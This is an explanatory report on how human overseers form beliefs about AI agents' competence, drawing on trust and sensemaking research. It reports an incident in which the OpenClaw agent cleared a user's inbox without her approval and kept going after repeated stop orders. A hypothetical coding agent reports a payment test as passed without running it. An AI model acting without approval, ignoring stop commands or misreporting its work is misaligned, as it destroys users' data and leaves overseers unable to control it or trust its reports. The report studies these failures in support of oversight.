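# How human overseers form and revise mental models of an AI agent's competence

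## What an overseer believes about an agent, and why it matters

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. It may read files, send messages, write and run code, or spend money. Its overseer, often the user, is the person responsible for checking, approving, correcting or stopping its work. No overseer can inspect every step, so much of the job depends on a mental model, the person's internal picture of how the system works. Overseers use this model to predict and explain what the system will do, and so to choose which outputs to read closely and which to accept without close reading. Regulators rely on that model being accurate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, under rules such as the European Union's AI Act, regulators expect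 overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, but offer little on whether a person can realistically do so at each decision point.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue directs alignment research, which aims to keep AI systems to the goals people set for them, at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat message, to sort her email. After it had behaved well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, she ran it on her real one. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. Screenshots described by Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* show that it planned to trash everything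 older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and that it carried on after Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes.

How much mail she lost is unclear. According to the agent's summary afterwards, it trashed or archived hundreds of messages, but according to the headline of the AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue*, it only tried to delete them. All of these accounts come from Yue's posts.

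A language model works from a context window, a limited store of text that holds the conversation and all the data the agent reads. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail, a step known as compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes what probably happened: the real inbox was large enough to fill the window, and Yue's instruction, which she had given only in the chat, was among the text the software compressed. Yue was less certain. She had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" lines she could find in the agent's configuration files, and thought she might have missed something.

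When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, its apology began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply is weak evidence for or against the instruction having been lost in compaction, although it seems to conflict with that explanation. Her question had just put the instruction back into the context window, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' accounts of their own behaviour did not reflect what had driven it.

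Yue called it a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence after those weeks with the toy inbox. She was right that the agent could sort mail and that it waited for approval on a small inbox, but she did not know where that stopped being true. She did not know that once its instructions became hazy, the agent would keep going rather than pause to ask. Nor did she know what it was trying to do, since an agent that sorts mail subject to her veto can look much like one that empties inboxes until the veto matters. She also lacked some basic facts about the tool. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded one-word command, "stop", and an instruction in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction.

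In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue that a driver's experience of an automated car should be measured by the number of distinct situations encountered, rather than by hours or kilometres alone. A driver who has watched the car hold its lane through the same wide motorway curve a hundred times is still inexperienced. By that measure, Yue's weeks of good results on the toy inbox covered something close to one situation. More runs there could not have warned her, because they would have looked the same whether or not the agent could retain an instruction in a large inbox.

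### Belief, trust and reliance

People build and repair mental models by sensemaking, which means connecting observations into an account that helps them understand a situation and guides action. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 1*, Matuschak quotes a definition by the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues, who stress that sensemaking is continuous and that people do it to anticipate where things are going. Yue was sensemaking when she tried to work out why the agent had gone ahead without her approval, though she did so only after the damage had occurred.

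A mental model includes beliefs about reliability, the share of an agent's outputs on a given kind of task that are correct. These beliefs are distinct from trust in the agent and from reliance on it, which means accepting its output or leaving a task to it. The standard account of how the three connect is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the person stands to lose something. In this account, which borrows its structure from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance. Trust plays a part because people must decide whether to rely on complex automation without fully understanding it.

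Other factors intervene at each step between what an operator believes about a system and whether they use it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters a great deal. In experiments by Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray, operators choosing between manual and automatic control leaned towards whichever they trusted more, themselves or the machine.

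A person can trust an agent too much and still rely on it too little if she overestimates herself even more. Suppose a bookkeeper oversees an agent that assigns invoices to accounts. The agent gets 90 in every 100 right, but she believes it gets 97 right, so she trusts it too much. She also believes that she gets 99 right herself, when she actually gets 85, so she does the invoices by hand and makes 15 errors where the agent would have made 10. Lowering her estimate of the agent to 90 would only reinforce this choice, so she needs to correct her estimate of her own accuracy.

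Laboratory evidence also suggests that reliance can change without trust changing, though the evidence needs careful reading. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people judge whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares. After the person answered, an automated aid gave its own answer, and the person could switch. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but the rate at which people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with them drifted upwards in the first group and downwards in the second.

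The difference between those two trends was statistically significant, but neither trend was significant on its own. Hidden learning is one possible explanation. Another is that people are often less sure of their mistaken answers. When an aid is always right, people disagree with it only when they are mistaken, so they might defer more often to a better aid without noticing that it is better. Under either explanation, an organisation that surveys its overseers about trust will not learn from their answers how they use the agent.

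Calibration is the match between how reliable an overseer thinks an agent is and how reliable it is. Lee and See define it as the match between trust and the system's capabilities, and call the two kinds of mismatch overtrust and distrust. They add two properties that an average can't show. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. An overseer whose confidence rises only from 80 to 85 per cent while true reliability ranges from 50 to 95 has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person's trust attaches to the right function at the right time. If an agent is right 95 per cent of the time when it summarises documents and 55 per cent when it schedules meetings, an overseer who estimates 75 per cent for everything is perfectly calibrated over an even mix of the two tasks but wrong by 20 points on each.

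Lee and See divide the information that supports well-placed trust into three kinds: performance (what the system does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Knowledge of purpose often arrives first. They report an experiment in which reading a description of what an automatic system was for gave operators high initial trust in it, before they had any record to judge by. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that OpenClaw's website opens by advertising that the product clears your inbox. Yue had that statement of purpose and weeks of performance to judge by. If her diagnosis is right, the fact that mattered was about process, and neither the advertisement nor the toy inbox would have led her to it.

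Trust then affects what a person sees next. People leave a system off if they distrust it, so they don't see evidence that might restore their trust. They monitor a trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that this feedback loop can turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one, as one operator uses the automation and comes to trust it more while another takes manual control and comes to trust it less.

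### Why an agent is harder to model than an autopilot

A thermostat measures one quantity and does one thing in response, and anyone in the room can feel the result. An autopilot or a ship's navigation system is much harder to understand. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But these systems do a limited set of things, and operators can learn them piece by piece. In the industrial simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

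A general-purpose agent handles tax questions, travel bookings and computer code through the same chat window, and its skill at one is an uncertain guide to its skill at another. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a sample of people. The model got 82 per cent right and the average person 67 per cent, but the model's successes bore no relation to how hard people found each problem. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but Dreyfuss and Raux presented the result as a sign of a deeper mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, not as a measure of the best models. People seem to expect an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected this even after seeing evidence against it.

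Unlike a thermostat, an agent can also change after the overseer has learned how it behaves. The supplier can replace its model with a new version while keeping the same name and interface, and what the overseer learned about the old version may not apply to the new one.

Much of an agent's work happens out of sight. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them and that may edit or delete files silently. Within a single agent, separate components may plan, execute and evaluate, and their interaction can obscure important information before a person sees any output. An operator who hands control to a pump controller can still watch the pump, but an overseer who hands a long task to an agent may see little more than a finished report.

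Applying the older account to agents therefore calls for some caution. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, observe that Lee and See wrote about mechanical automation, which had essentially no social side, and they extend the model to systems that converse and negotiate as a coworker might. The distinctions between belief, trust and reliance still apply reasonably well to agents. It is much less settled whether people form beliefs about a conversational agent the way they did about a pump.

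### Four accounts of how the beliefs form

According to the data-frame theory, which Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced in 2006, people fit what they observe into a frame, an explanatory structure that also guides what they look for next (*Data-Frame Theory*, Gary Klein's website). A second account, which goes back to Lee and Moray's experiments in the 1990s, is that people keep a running estimate of how good the system is and move it part of the way towards each new outcome. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge an AI system as they would a person, and assume that what is hard for humans is hard for the machine. Mitchell and colleagues, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" of 1983, argue that the problem lies in the overseer's situation, because agents and the way companies deploy them deprive people of the information, attention and practice they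 need to judge well.

The accounts can be combined, and Yue's weeks with the toy inbox fit all of them. She may have come to see the agent as a careful assistant and taken each run as another example of its care. Each success would have raised her estimate of its competence a little. A human assistant who had waited for approval for weeks would be unlikely to forget to do so just because there was more mail. And because the inbox was small, she had no chance to see compaction happen.

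They differ over what would have changed her mind in time. If she was keeping a running estimate, a few failures on the toy inbox should have been enough. If she was holding on to a frame, she might have explained those failures away. If she was judging the agent as a person, the kind of failure would have mattered more than the number, and a blunder no human would make would have lowered her confidence the most. If she lacked evidence, she needed a trial on a copy of a very large inbox.

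## How researchers find out what an overseer believes

To test these accounts, researchers need to know what overseers believed before and after an agent failed. They cannot observe beliefs directly, so they rely on elicitation, which means any method for getting a person's mental model into a form that others can examine. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a review by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, lists eleven such methods. It concludes that people may not be able to tell a researcher everything they understand about a system, but that they can describe a good deal of it with enough structure and prompting.

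### Asking people to describe the system

In a think-aloud study, a person works with the system and says whatever comes to mind, and the researcher analyses the transcript. Katy Gero and colleagues used the method with people playing a word-guessing game with an AI. The method records beliefs while people are using them. But transcripts take a long time to analyse, and Villareale and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, object that mental models are often unconscious, so people can't voice them. An overseer who has skipped an agent's test files out of habit for months will probably not mention them.

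Interviews give the researcher more control. The interviewer can ask questions during the task, or replay a recording afterwards and ask the person to explain each decision. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking whether the person can imagine circumstances in which the software would give wrong answers, a subject that might never come up in an hour of thinking aloud. The results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and questions asked during the task interrupt it.

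Questionnaires are cheaper. Researchers can use them to test what people know about the system, or to ask people to predict its behaviour or explain it in their own words. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice answers can make understanding look better than it is, because people can guess, or recognise an answer they could not have produced. According to the paper, there are also no known shared guidelines for writing mental-model questionnaires, which makes it hard to compare scores across studies.

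A researcher can also ask someone to draw the system or explain it to another person (known as teach-back). To score the result, the researcher breaks it into separate claims and counts how many also appear in an expert's account. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains six claims, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Someone who gave three of the six would score 50 per cent. This score measures only omissions, so the researcher has to count false beliefs separately, and these may matter more for an overseer. The review also cites a 2002 study in which people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better.

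### Predictions, ratings and behaviour

In a prediction task, the researcher shows people a set of cases, asks what the system will do in each, and compares their answers with what it did. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Markelle Kelly and colleagues had people estimate an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and paid them more for closer estimates. They then used an item response model, a statistical tool from educational testing, to infer what abilities people thought the agent had. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with every prediction. They add that researchers need a clear rationale for their choice of cases. If all the cases are easy, an overseer can score well without knowing where the agent fails.

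The way researchers score predictions also matters, because a correlation doesn't show whether people consistently guess too high or too low. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activity inside the model. The two were positively correlated for all fifteen traits the researchers could analyse, but people overestimated the desirable traits and underestimated the undesirable ones.

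Researchers can also ask overseers to rate the agent's reliability after every trial. These ratings track belief over time, which researchers need in order to tell whether people notice that an agent has changed. However, a single number does not show why the overseer chose it or which tasks it applies to. Ratings may also miss changes that show up in what people do, as Holland and colleagues' experiment suggested.

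Some researchers infer overseers' beliefs from behaviour instead of asking about them. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with a machine translation into English. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine's version or request a professional one. A separate program then tried to answer a question from the finished text, so participants' general knowledge could not help. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence they had retranslated, and a wrong answer lost six points. The best score came from replacing only the sentence with the damaging error, so the gap between that score and a participant's actual score indicates how well the participant knew where the translator went wrong.

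The gap shrank over the session for people with intermediate or fluent French, but it grew for those with basic French, who tended to request more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Their choices reflected caution as well as beliefs about the translator. Accuracy alone would also have been misleading, because participants who saw likely errors highlighted had the highest rate of correct answers, 70 per cent, but the lowest average score. They often replaced whatever was highlighted, which lowered their score. With only 15 people in each condition, these differences need a larger replication. Han and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had learned to look for, and the cues they named largely matched the types of error the researchers had identified in advance.

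Villareale and Zhu looked for mental models in the board game *Hey Robot*, where players try to get a smart speaker to say a target word without saying it themselves. Each question gives some evidence of what the player thinks will work. For "flying", players asked how a bird travels. Later they packed their questions with search terms. For "Jurassic Park", they asked which film Richard Attenborough was in during the 1990s. Villareale and Zhu infer that the players had noticed the speaker responding to keywords instead of understanding whole sentences. That is plausible, but players might also have copied a style of question that had worked for a teammate. The observations are preliminary and come from a single game session. Villareale and Zhu had to listen to what players said between rounds to find out whether they blamed themselves or the speaker for a failure.

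### One overseer, three answers

Suppose a developer called Ruth supervises a coding agent that fixes bugs and makes changes to her company's database. The agent runs automated tests on its work and sends each change to her for approval.

A researcher first asks Ruth, who oversees a coding agent, to explain the agent to a new colleague. Ruth draws a loop: the agent reads the project, writes a change, runs the tests, and tries again until they pass. She says work is sound if it passes the tests. The researcher then describes twenty past jobs, ten bug fixes and ten database changes, all of which passed the tests, and asks her which were correct. Her explanation implies that all twenty were, but she picks all ten bug fixes and only four of the database changes. Finally, the researcher finds in the approval log that Ruth reads nearly every bug fix line by line and approves most database changes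 within a minute.

Ruth's explanation suggests that she sees no difference between the two kinds of work. Her predictions suggest that she thinks the agent is much worse at databases, and her approvals suggest that she trusts it more with them. All three records can be accurate. The explanation is a simple account for a newcomer, while the predictions draw on incidents she remembers. The approvals depend on how much time she has as well as what she believes, since a bug fix is ten lines long and a database change may be six hundred. The company could improve her oversight by giving her more time to check database changes, since she already knows that the agent struggles with them.

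The drawing also reveals a mistake that the other two methods would probably miss. Ruth has drawn a wall around the files listed in .gitignore because she assumes the agent can't read them. The version-control program Git leaves files on this list out of a project's shared history, and developers often put files containing passwords on it. The example comes from Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a September 2026 proposal for a workshop the following year, which points out that a user with this belief may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company.

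Real participants show similar mismatches in a minority of cases. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants saw a ranked feed, practised with feedback, predicted which of two new posts would rank higher, and described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Those whose description fully matched the real rule got 97.5 per cent of predictions right, while those whose description was completely wrong averaged 55 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

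Yet 8 per cent of all participants got at least 80 per cent right while describing a rule that matched the real one weakly or not at all. One woman scored 87 per cent by putting the post with fewer words on top, although the algorithm used a formula combining likes, retweets and views. The two rules happened to put mostly the same posts on top in that set. An overseer with a rule like hers would do well until the mix of tasks changed, and a prediction test drawn from the old mix would not reveal the error. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which people similarly controlled a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. For this reason, they recommend using more than one method.

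### Does asking create the model?

A more basic objection applies to every method that asks people to describe what they believe. Ruth may never have had a general theory of her agent. When a researcher asks how it works, she has to say something, so she puts together an answer on the spot, and the researcher records it as a belief she has held for months.

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that experimental procedures tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. Self-explanation improves understanding, so an interview may change the mental model it is supposed to record. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure about an algorithm hold several loose theories at once and may pick one afterwards to explain what they saw. One of their participants thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets,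 the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how these combined. That theory seems too vague to have guided any particular prediction.

The usual reply is that prediction tasks avoid much of this problem. Ruth can say whether a given database change was correct without having a theory or putting one into words, and the researcher can check her answer against the record. Mueller and colleagues consider prediction tasks followed by interviews a promising way to study mental models. The order matters because an explanation Ruth makes up after her last prediction can't have influenced her predictions.

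This reply is good, but it does not entirely remove the difficulty. A prediction task may also raise a question Ruth has never considered, and feedback on her answers would teach her about the agent. More than 50 of Popowski and colleagues' participants reported adding features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong. Researchers can limit this by withholding feedback. They can also question only some of the overseers in a study, then compare how the two groups later supervise the agent.

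An account that someone builds on the spot still has some value, because overseers have to build one whenever an agent surprises them, as Yue did after her inbox began to empty. But a researcher can't assume that the account guided the overseer's earlier approvals.

### Why self-rated calibration is not calibration

Regulators and employers care about calibration, and one way to measure it is to ask overseers whether their trust is calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about one system of each person's choice. To measure trust calibration, the survey asked whether they felt that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could judge when to trust it. Their answers correlated at 0.63 with how much they trusted the system and at 0.60 with how much they said they relied on it.

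The survey did not record which kind of system each person had in mind, so their trust could not be compared with the system's performance. Rehman states that the measure captures people's belief that their trust is well calibrated, and that those who trust a system may simply feel confident in their trust, even when it is excessive.

A better-worded question would not solve this. Suppose that 70 per cent of the agent's changes are sound and Ruth believes the figure is 90. Asked whether her trust matches the agent's performance, she will say yes, because if she thought 90 was too high she would already have lowered it. A colleague who believes the figure is 70 will give the same answer, though Ruth's estimate is 20 points too high. An overseer can consult only her own belief, so measuring her calibration requires both her estimate and a separate record of how often the agent was right. If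 a company used self-ratings instead, and the pattern in Rehman's survey held among its staff, its most trusting overseers would tend to appear the best calibrated.

### What researchers have yet to work out for agents

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review by Téo Sanchez, Oleksandra Vereschak and Ophelia Deroy, covers 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others explored lay theories about a class of systems. A study of lay theories may be little help in finding out what Ruth thinks of the agent she uses every day.

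The studies also differed in what they took a mental model to be. Researchers have traditionally separated functional models, which concern how a system behaves, from structural models, which concern how it works inside. The review found that some researchers instead assumed that people understand an AI system by analogy or as if it were a person. This matters for the accounts this report compares, because a test of Ruth's predictions might not reveal that she thinks of the agent as a junior colleague.

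The review found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the customs of their field than on any theory of mental models, especially in research on explainable AI and automated driving. So when drivers and users of decision aids seem to think about their systems differently, part of the difference may come from how researchers asked. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine practical guidelines meant to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately and make their results easier to compare.

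In the workshop proposal, Sanchez and colleagues argue that generative and agentic systems may make mental models harder both to form and to elicit, because the systems are opaque, adapt, and increasingly act for the user across files, applications and the web. They leave open which methods suit such systems, whether results from different methods are comparable, and how to follow a mental model that keeps changing as the person works with the agent. The organisers plan to have participants practise by eliciting each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator.

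Ruth's case suggests why the older methods may need adapting. In the prediction task, she only had to say whether finished changes were correct. An agent may open fifty files while making a correct change, and her mistake about .gitignore is about what it does with those files. To find that mistake, a researcher would have to ask her to predict the agent's steps as well as its results.

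## Overseers fit what they see into a frame

Ruth drew her coding agent as a loop that ends when the tests pass. If people understand events by fitting them into a frame, that picture will affect what she notices the next time the agent does something odd. When she reads in a report that the tests passed, she will think the job is finished and have little reason to read on.

### Plausible stories

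The organisational theorist Karl Weick developed this idea in his 1995 book *Sensemaking in Organizations*. In his account, people facing a confusing situation pick a few cues out of a stream of events and build a plausible story around them. They put plausibility before accuracy because they only need to understand the situation well enough to act. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply this to machine learning. They propose that once people have a plausible explanation for a system's prediction, they are not inclined to look for the accurate one. They derive this claim from Weick's theory, not from an experiment.

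Weick was fairly optimistic about rough stories. He thought that acting on one produces new information, which people can use to correct the story. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007), in *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, object that the theory takes this correction for granted. One of their examples is a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949. The smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, had managed ravine fires many times and believed they would manage this one. Thirteen of them died, unable to drop their tools or to accept an order to take refuge in an escape fire, which firefighters light to clear the ground of fuel. In Morrison and colleagues' view, people in such disasters keep interpreting events, but from a story that no longer fits the facts.

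### How a frame works

*Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) offers a more detailed theory, which allows for both correction and failure. It starts from the claim that people always bring some frame to events, however minimal. The frame can be a story, map, script or diagnosis. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a report for the US Army, describes how people use a frame.

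One or two early cues serve as anchors that bring a frame to mind, and people use three or four anchors at most. The frame then guides what they look for, which messages they dismiss as noise and how they connect the rest. What they find may fill out the frame or clash with it, so the data also shape the frame.

People with different frames can therefore see different evidence in the same events. For example, a log entry showing that a job took forty seconds is a warning only to someone who expected it to take four minutes.

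Sieck and colleagues describe a real case from Afghanistan in 2002. American forces received reports that a provincial governor was meeting their adversaries. Most Americans there believed that all Afghan officials were corrupt, and they concluded that he was hostile. The officer responsible for the area thought the governor didn't realise how the meetings looked. After a second report of such a meeting in July, the officer began to lean towards thinking the governor was hostile. By late July, when he heard that the governor had been out of town for two or three weeks, he was torn between the two explanations. In August he learned that there were good reasons for the trip and that the governor had made long trips before, and he leaned back towards his first view. A meeting in late August finally persuaded him of a third explanation that fitted the reported meetings as well as the other two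 had, which was that the governor was trying to improve relations between local groups.

The theory does not require people to have a complete mental model of a system. Sieck and colleagues argue that even most experts rely on fragments, such as a rule of thumb or a link between one cause and one effect, and assemble them into an account when they need one. If so, Ruth may have put together her explanation of the agent only when a researcher asked for it.

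The account is plausible for AI agents because no overseer can read every line of a log. An overseer uses her frame to choose which lines to read, and this can lead her to skip an important one.

### A test the agent never ran

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice, and then to run the payment test. The agent cannot reach the database the test needs, so it never runs the test, but it reports that the test passed. In the data-frame model, Ruth may do any of six things with her frame, in no fixed order.

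Her anchors are the agent's good record on bug fixes and the word "passed". They suggest a careful engineer who has finished a job. She reads the ten changed lines of code, ignores the log, and elaborates the frame by filling in its gaps. She supposes that the agent did what a careful engineer would have done: reproduced the double charge, watched the test fail, corrected the code and ran the test again, though none of this is in the report.

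Then she notices that the whole job took forty seconds, when the payment test alone usually takes four minutes, and she begins to question the frame. She might preserve it by supposing that the agent reused results from an earlier run. Sieck and colleagues call an argument that explains away a mismatch in this way a knowledge shield. Her argument is plausible, because software often does reuse earlier results, and if it satisfies her she will approve the fix.

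She might instead compare two frames, one in which the agent ran the test and one in which it skipped it. The log will contain the command that starts the test only if the agent ran it. She looks, and the command is missing. She can no longer think of the agent as a careful engineer, so she has to seek a new frame. Further down the log, she finds that the database refused a connection. She also knows from using chatbots that a language model can write a confident answer without any basis. She combines these facts into a new frame, in which the agent's report is a piece of writing that may or may not match what the agent did.

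Adopting that account is reframing, and it changes how she sees earlier events. She was pleased when a job last month also finished surprisingly fast, but now she counts it as evidence and goes back to check it. Her goals also change, and she starts running the payment test herself. She might also conclude that the agent meant to mislead her, but that is a separate judgment about its aims.

### What experts did differently

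Sieck and colleagues developed the model over three years, mostly with army specialists in information operations, the military work of influencing what people in a region believe and do. In the first study, six experts and six novices read reports based on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. They read 11 to 17 reports in each scenario, one at a time, and said what they thought was happening. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp caused a cholera outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to another camp. The researchers mixed in reports unrelated to the main events.

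Experts and novices reasoned in much the same way. Both looked for causes and effects, and both tried to connect even the irrelevant reports. The experts knew more, so they found more connections, and they were more likely to question the quality of reports that novices took at face value.

The researchers later recoded the remarks in 11 participants' summaries by type. Elaborating the frame made up 64 per cent of the experts' sensemaking remarks and 61 per cent of the novices', while questioning it made up 32 and 37 per cent. Neither group did much comparing. The differences were not statistically significant, though a sample of 11 could easily hide a real one. If anything, the experts hedged less than the novices, although the researchers had considered that experts might keep a more open mind and so sound less certain.

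For the last study, the researchers recruited 60 people: 20 members of the public, 23 trainees and 17 people with field experience, four of whom their peers had named as experts. All read the story of the Afghan governor without its ending. Of those with field experience, 77 per cent questioned the evidence against him, compared with 45 per cent of the public. The experienced group was also more confident of understanding the situation (71 per cent against 53). An overseer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether she is still asking questions.

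The trainees were as confident as the experienced group, but only 17 per cent of them considered that the governor might be friendly to the United States, compared with about half of each of the other groups. Perhaps their training had given them a frame without the experience to doubt it. This is a guess from one scenario, but it would be worth checking in people who have just finished a course on an AI tool.

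The same people also read about a bus that took Serb students in Kosovo to college under American escort. When the army withdrew the armoured vehicles in stages, daily ridership fell from between 60 and 80 to 10. Nearly three quarters of the participants recognised this fall as the main problem, whatever their experience. Far fewer asked why the students had stopped riding: 10 per cent of the public, 4 per cent of the trainees, 23 per cent of those with field experience and two of the four experts. Similar proportions asked whether someone else was making the decision. The students' mothers were keeping them off the bus, but only three of the 60 participants thought of the family, and experience made no difference.

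Experience helped people ask a useful question about the anomaly, but it did not help them notice it or guess the answer. Sieck and colleagues compare this with a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, in which people tried to work out how genes control other genes. All of them started with a mistaken hypothesis and got results that did not fit it. Those who set out to explain the odd results tended to find the right answer, while nobody who kept looking for support for the hypothesis did.

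The evidence on experts is weak, since a result of two out of four could easily have been different. But it suggests that alerting Ruth to the forty seconds would solve only part of her problem. Most people in the bus study saw the anomaly but did not ask what had caused it.

### How people hold on to a wrong frame

*Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003) defines fixation error as sticking to a single presumed diagnosis despite mounting cues that it is wrong. Sieck et al. found something similar in 14 accounts by colleagues who had got lost while driving. They describe lost drivers as "bending the map", or explaining away each mismatch between the map and the road. A driver who comes to a bridge that is not on the map, for example, may decide that the map is old.

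Each of these explanations can be sensible on its own, but a person who explains away each anomaly as it comes up never considers the anomalies together. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent skips tests. Over two months she sees five oddities, each three times as likely if the agent skips tests as if it doesn't. The first should raise her suspicion to about 14 per cent, which is still low enough to let the matter drop. If the oddities are independent of one another, all five together should raise it to about 93 per cent. But if she explains each one away and goes back to 5 per cent, her suspicion will never rise above 14 per cent.

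Rudolph studied fixation in 39 trainee anaesthetists, each working in a realistic simulated operating room. The patient was a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out, and her blood oxygen was falling. Asthma, a collapsed lung and several other diagnoses were plausible, but there was evidence against all of them except the true cause, mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Treatments for the other conditions brought no lasting improvement.

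Nine of the doctors diagnosed the blockage and seven resolved it. Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they had gone about the problem, and Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, report the averages for each group:

| Approach | Doctors | Resolved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps per diagnosis |
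|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

None of the 11 fixated doctors recovered. They had thought of other diagnoses, but they kept returning to their favourite and often repeated the same treatment. Considering more possibilities, which earlier research had generally recommended as the cure for fixation, did not help the "vagabonds", the largest group. They considered more diagnoses than anyone else but moved on before testing any properly, and none of these doctors recovered either.

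The adaptive doctors worked through the standard steps for one diagnosis, and when those didn't work, they moved on to another. Each step gave them new information that helped them rule something out. Rudolph concludes that the failures came from limits in reflection and communication, not from gaps in technical knowledge.

The study covers only one simulated emergency. Rudolph also grouped the doctors by her own reading of what they said and did, so the differences in treatment steps partly reflect how she sorted them. The difference in outcomes is still striking. In Ruth's case, a vagabond would suspect reused results, then the clock, then the database, then a new version of the agent, without ever opening the log.

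Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a doctor becomes fixated. Let P be how plausible the doctor finds the leading diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and let C be how well the available evidence supports it, on the same scale. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to the evidence:

w = (1 − P)^k

The exponent k differs between people and is higher for those who stop listening sooner. The doctor's view then moves towards

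wC + (1 − w)

where the second part stands for the doctor's existing belief that the diagnosis is right.

Suppose a doctor finds a diagnosis moderately plausible, at 0.5, and then sees evidence against it, at 0.2. If k is 0.5, the weight on the evidence is about 0.71 and the doctor's view moves down towards 0.43. If k is 1, the weight is 0.5 and the view moves up towards 0.6, so the doctor becomes more confident after seeing evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. When k is 1, the formula simplifies to P + C(1 − P), which is never less than P, so no evidence can lower the doctor's confidence.

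A rival diagnosis can still rescue such a doctor. In the model, doctors develop an alternative while they work, and switch when it becomes more plausible than the diagnosis they hold. But they develop it more slowly once the plausibility of the leading diagnosis passes 0.5, and stop when it reaches 1, so the alternative has to emerge early. Morrison and colleagues designed these equations to reproduce the patterns Rudolph had seen, so they show that such a loop would be enough to produce fixation, but not that the doctors actually thought this way.

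But Morrison and colleagues argue that some self-reinforcing confidence is essential, because it keeps a person with one diagnosis long enough to test it. By this argument, when Ruth sees the first odd log entry, she should hold her view of the agent firmly enough to work out what she should expect to see if it is right, and then check for it.

### Frames for an AI partner

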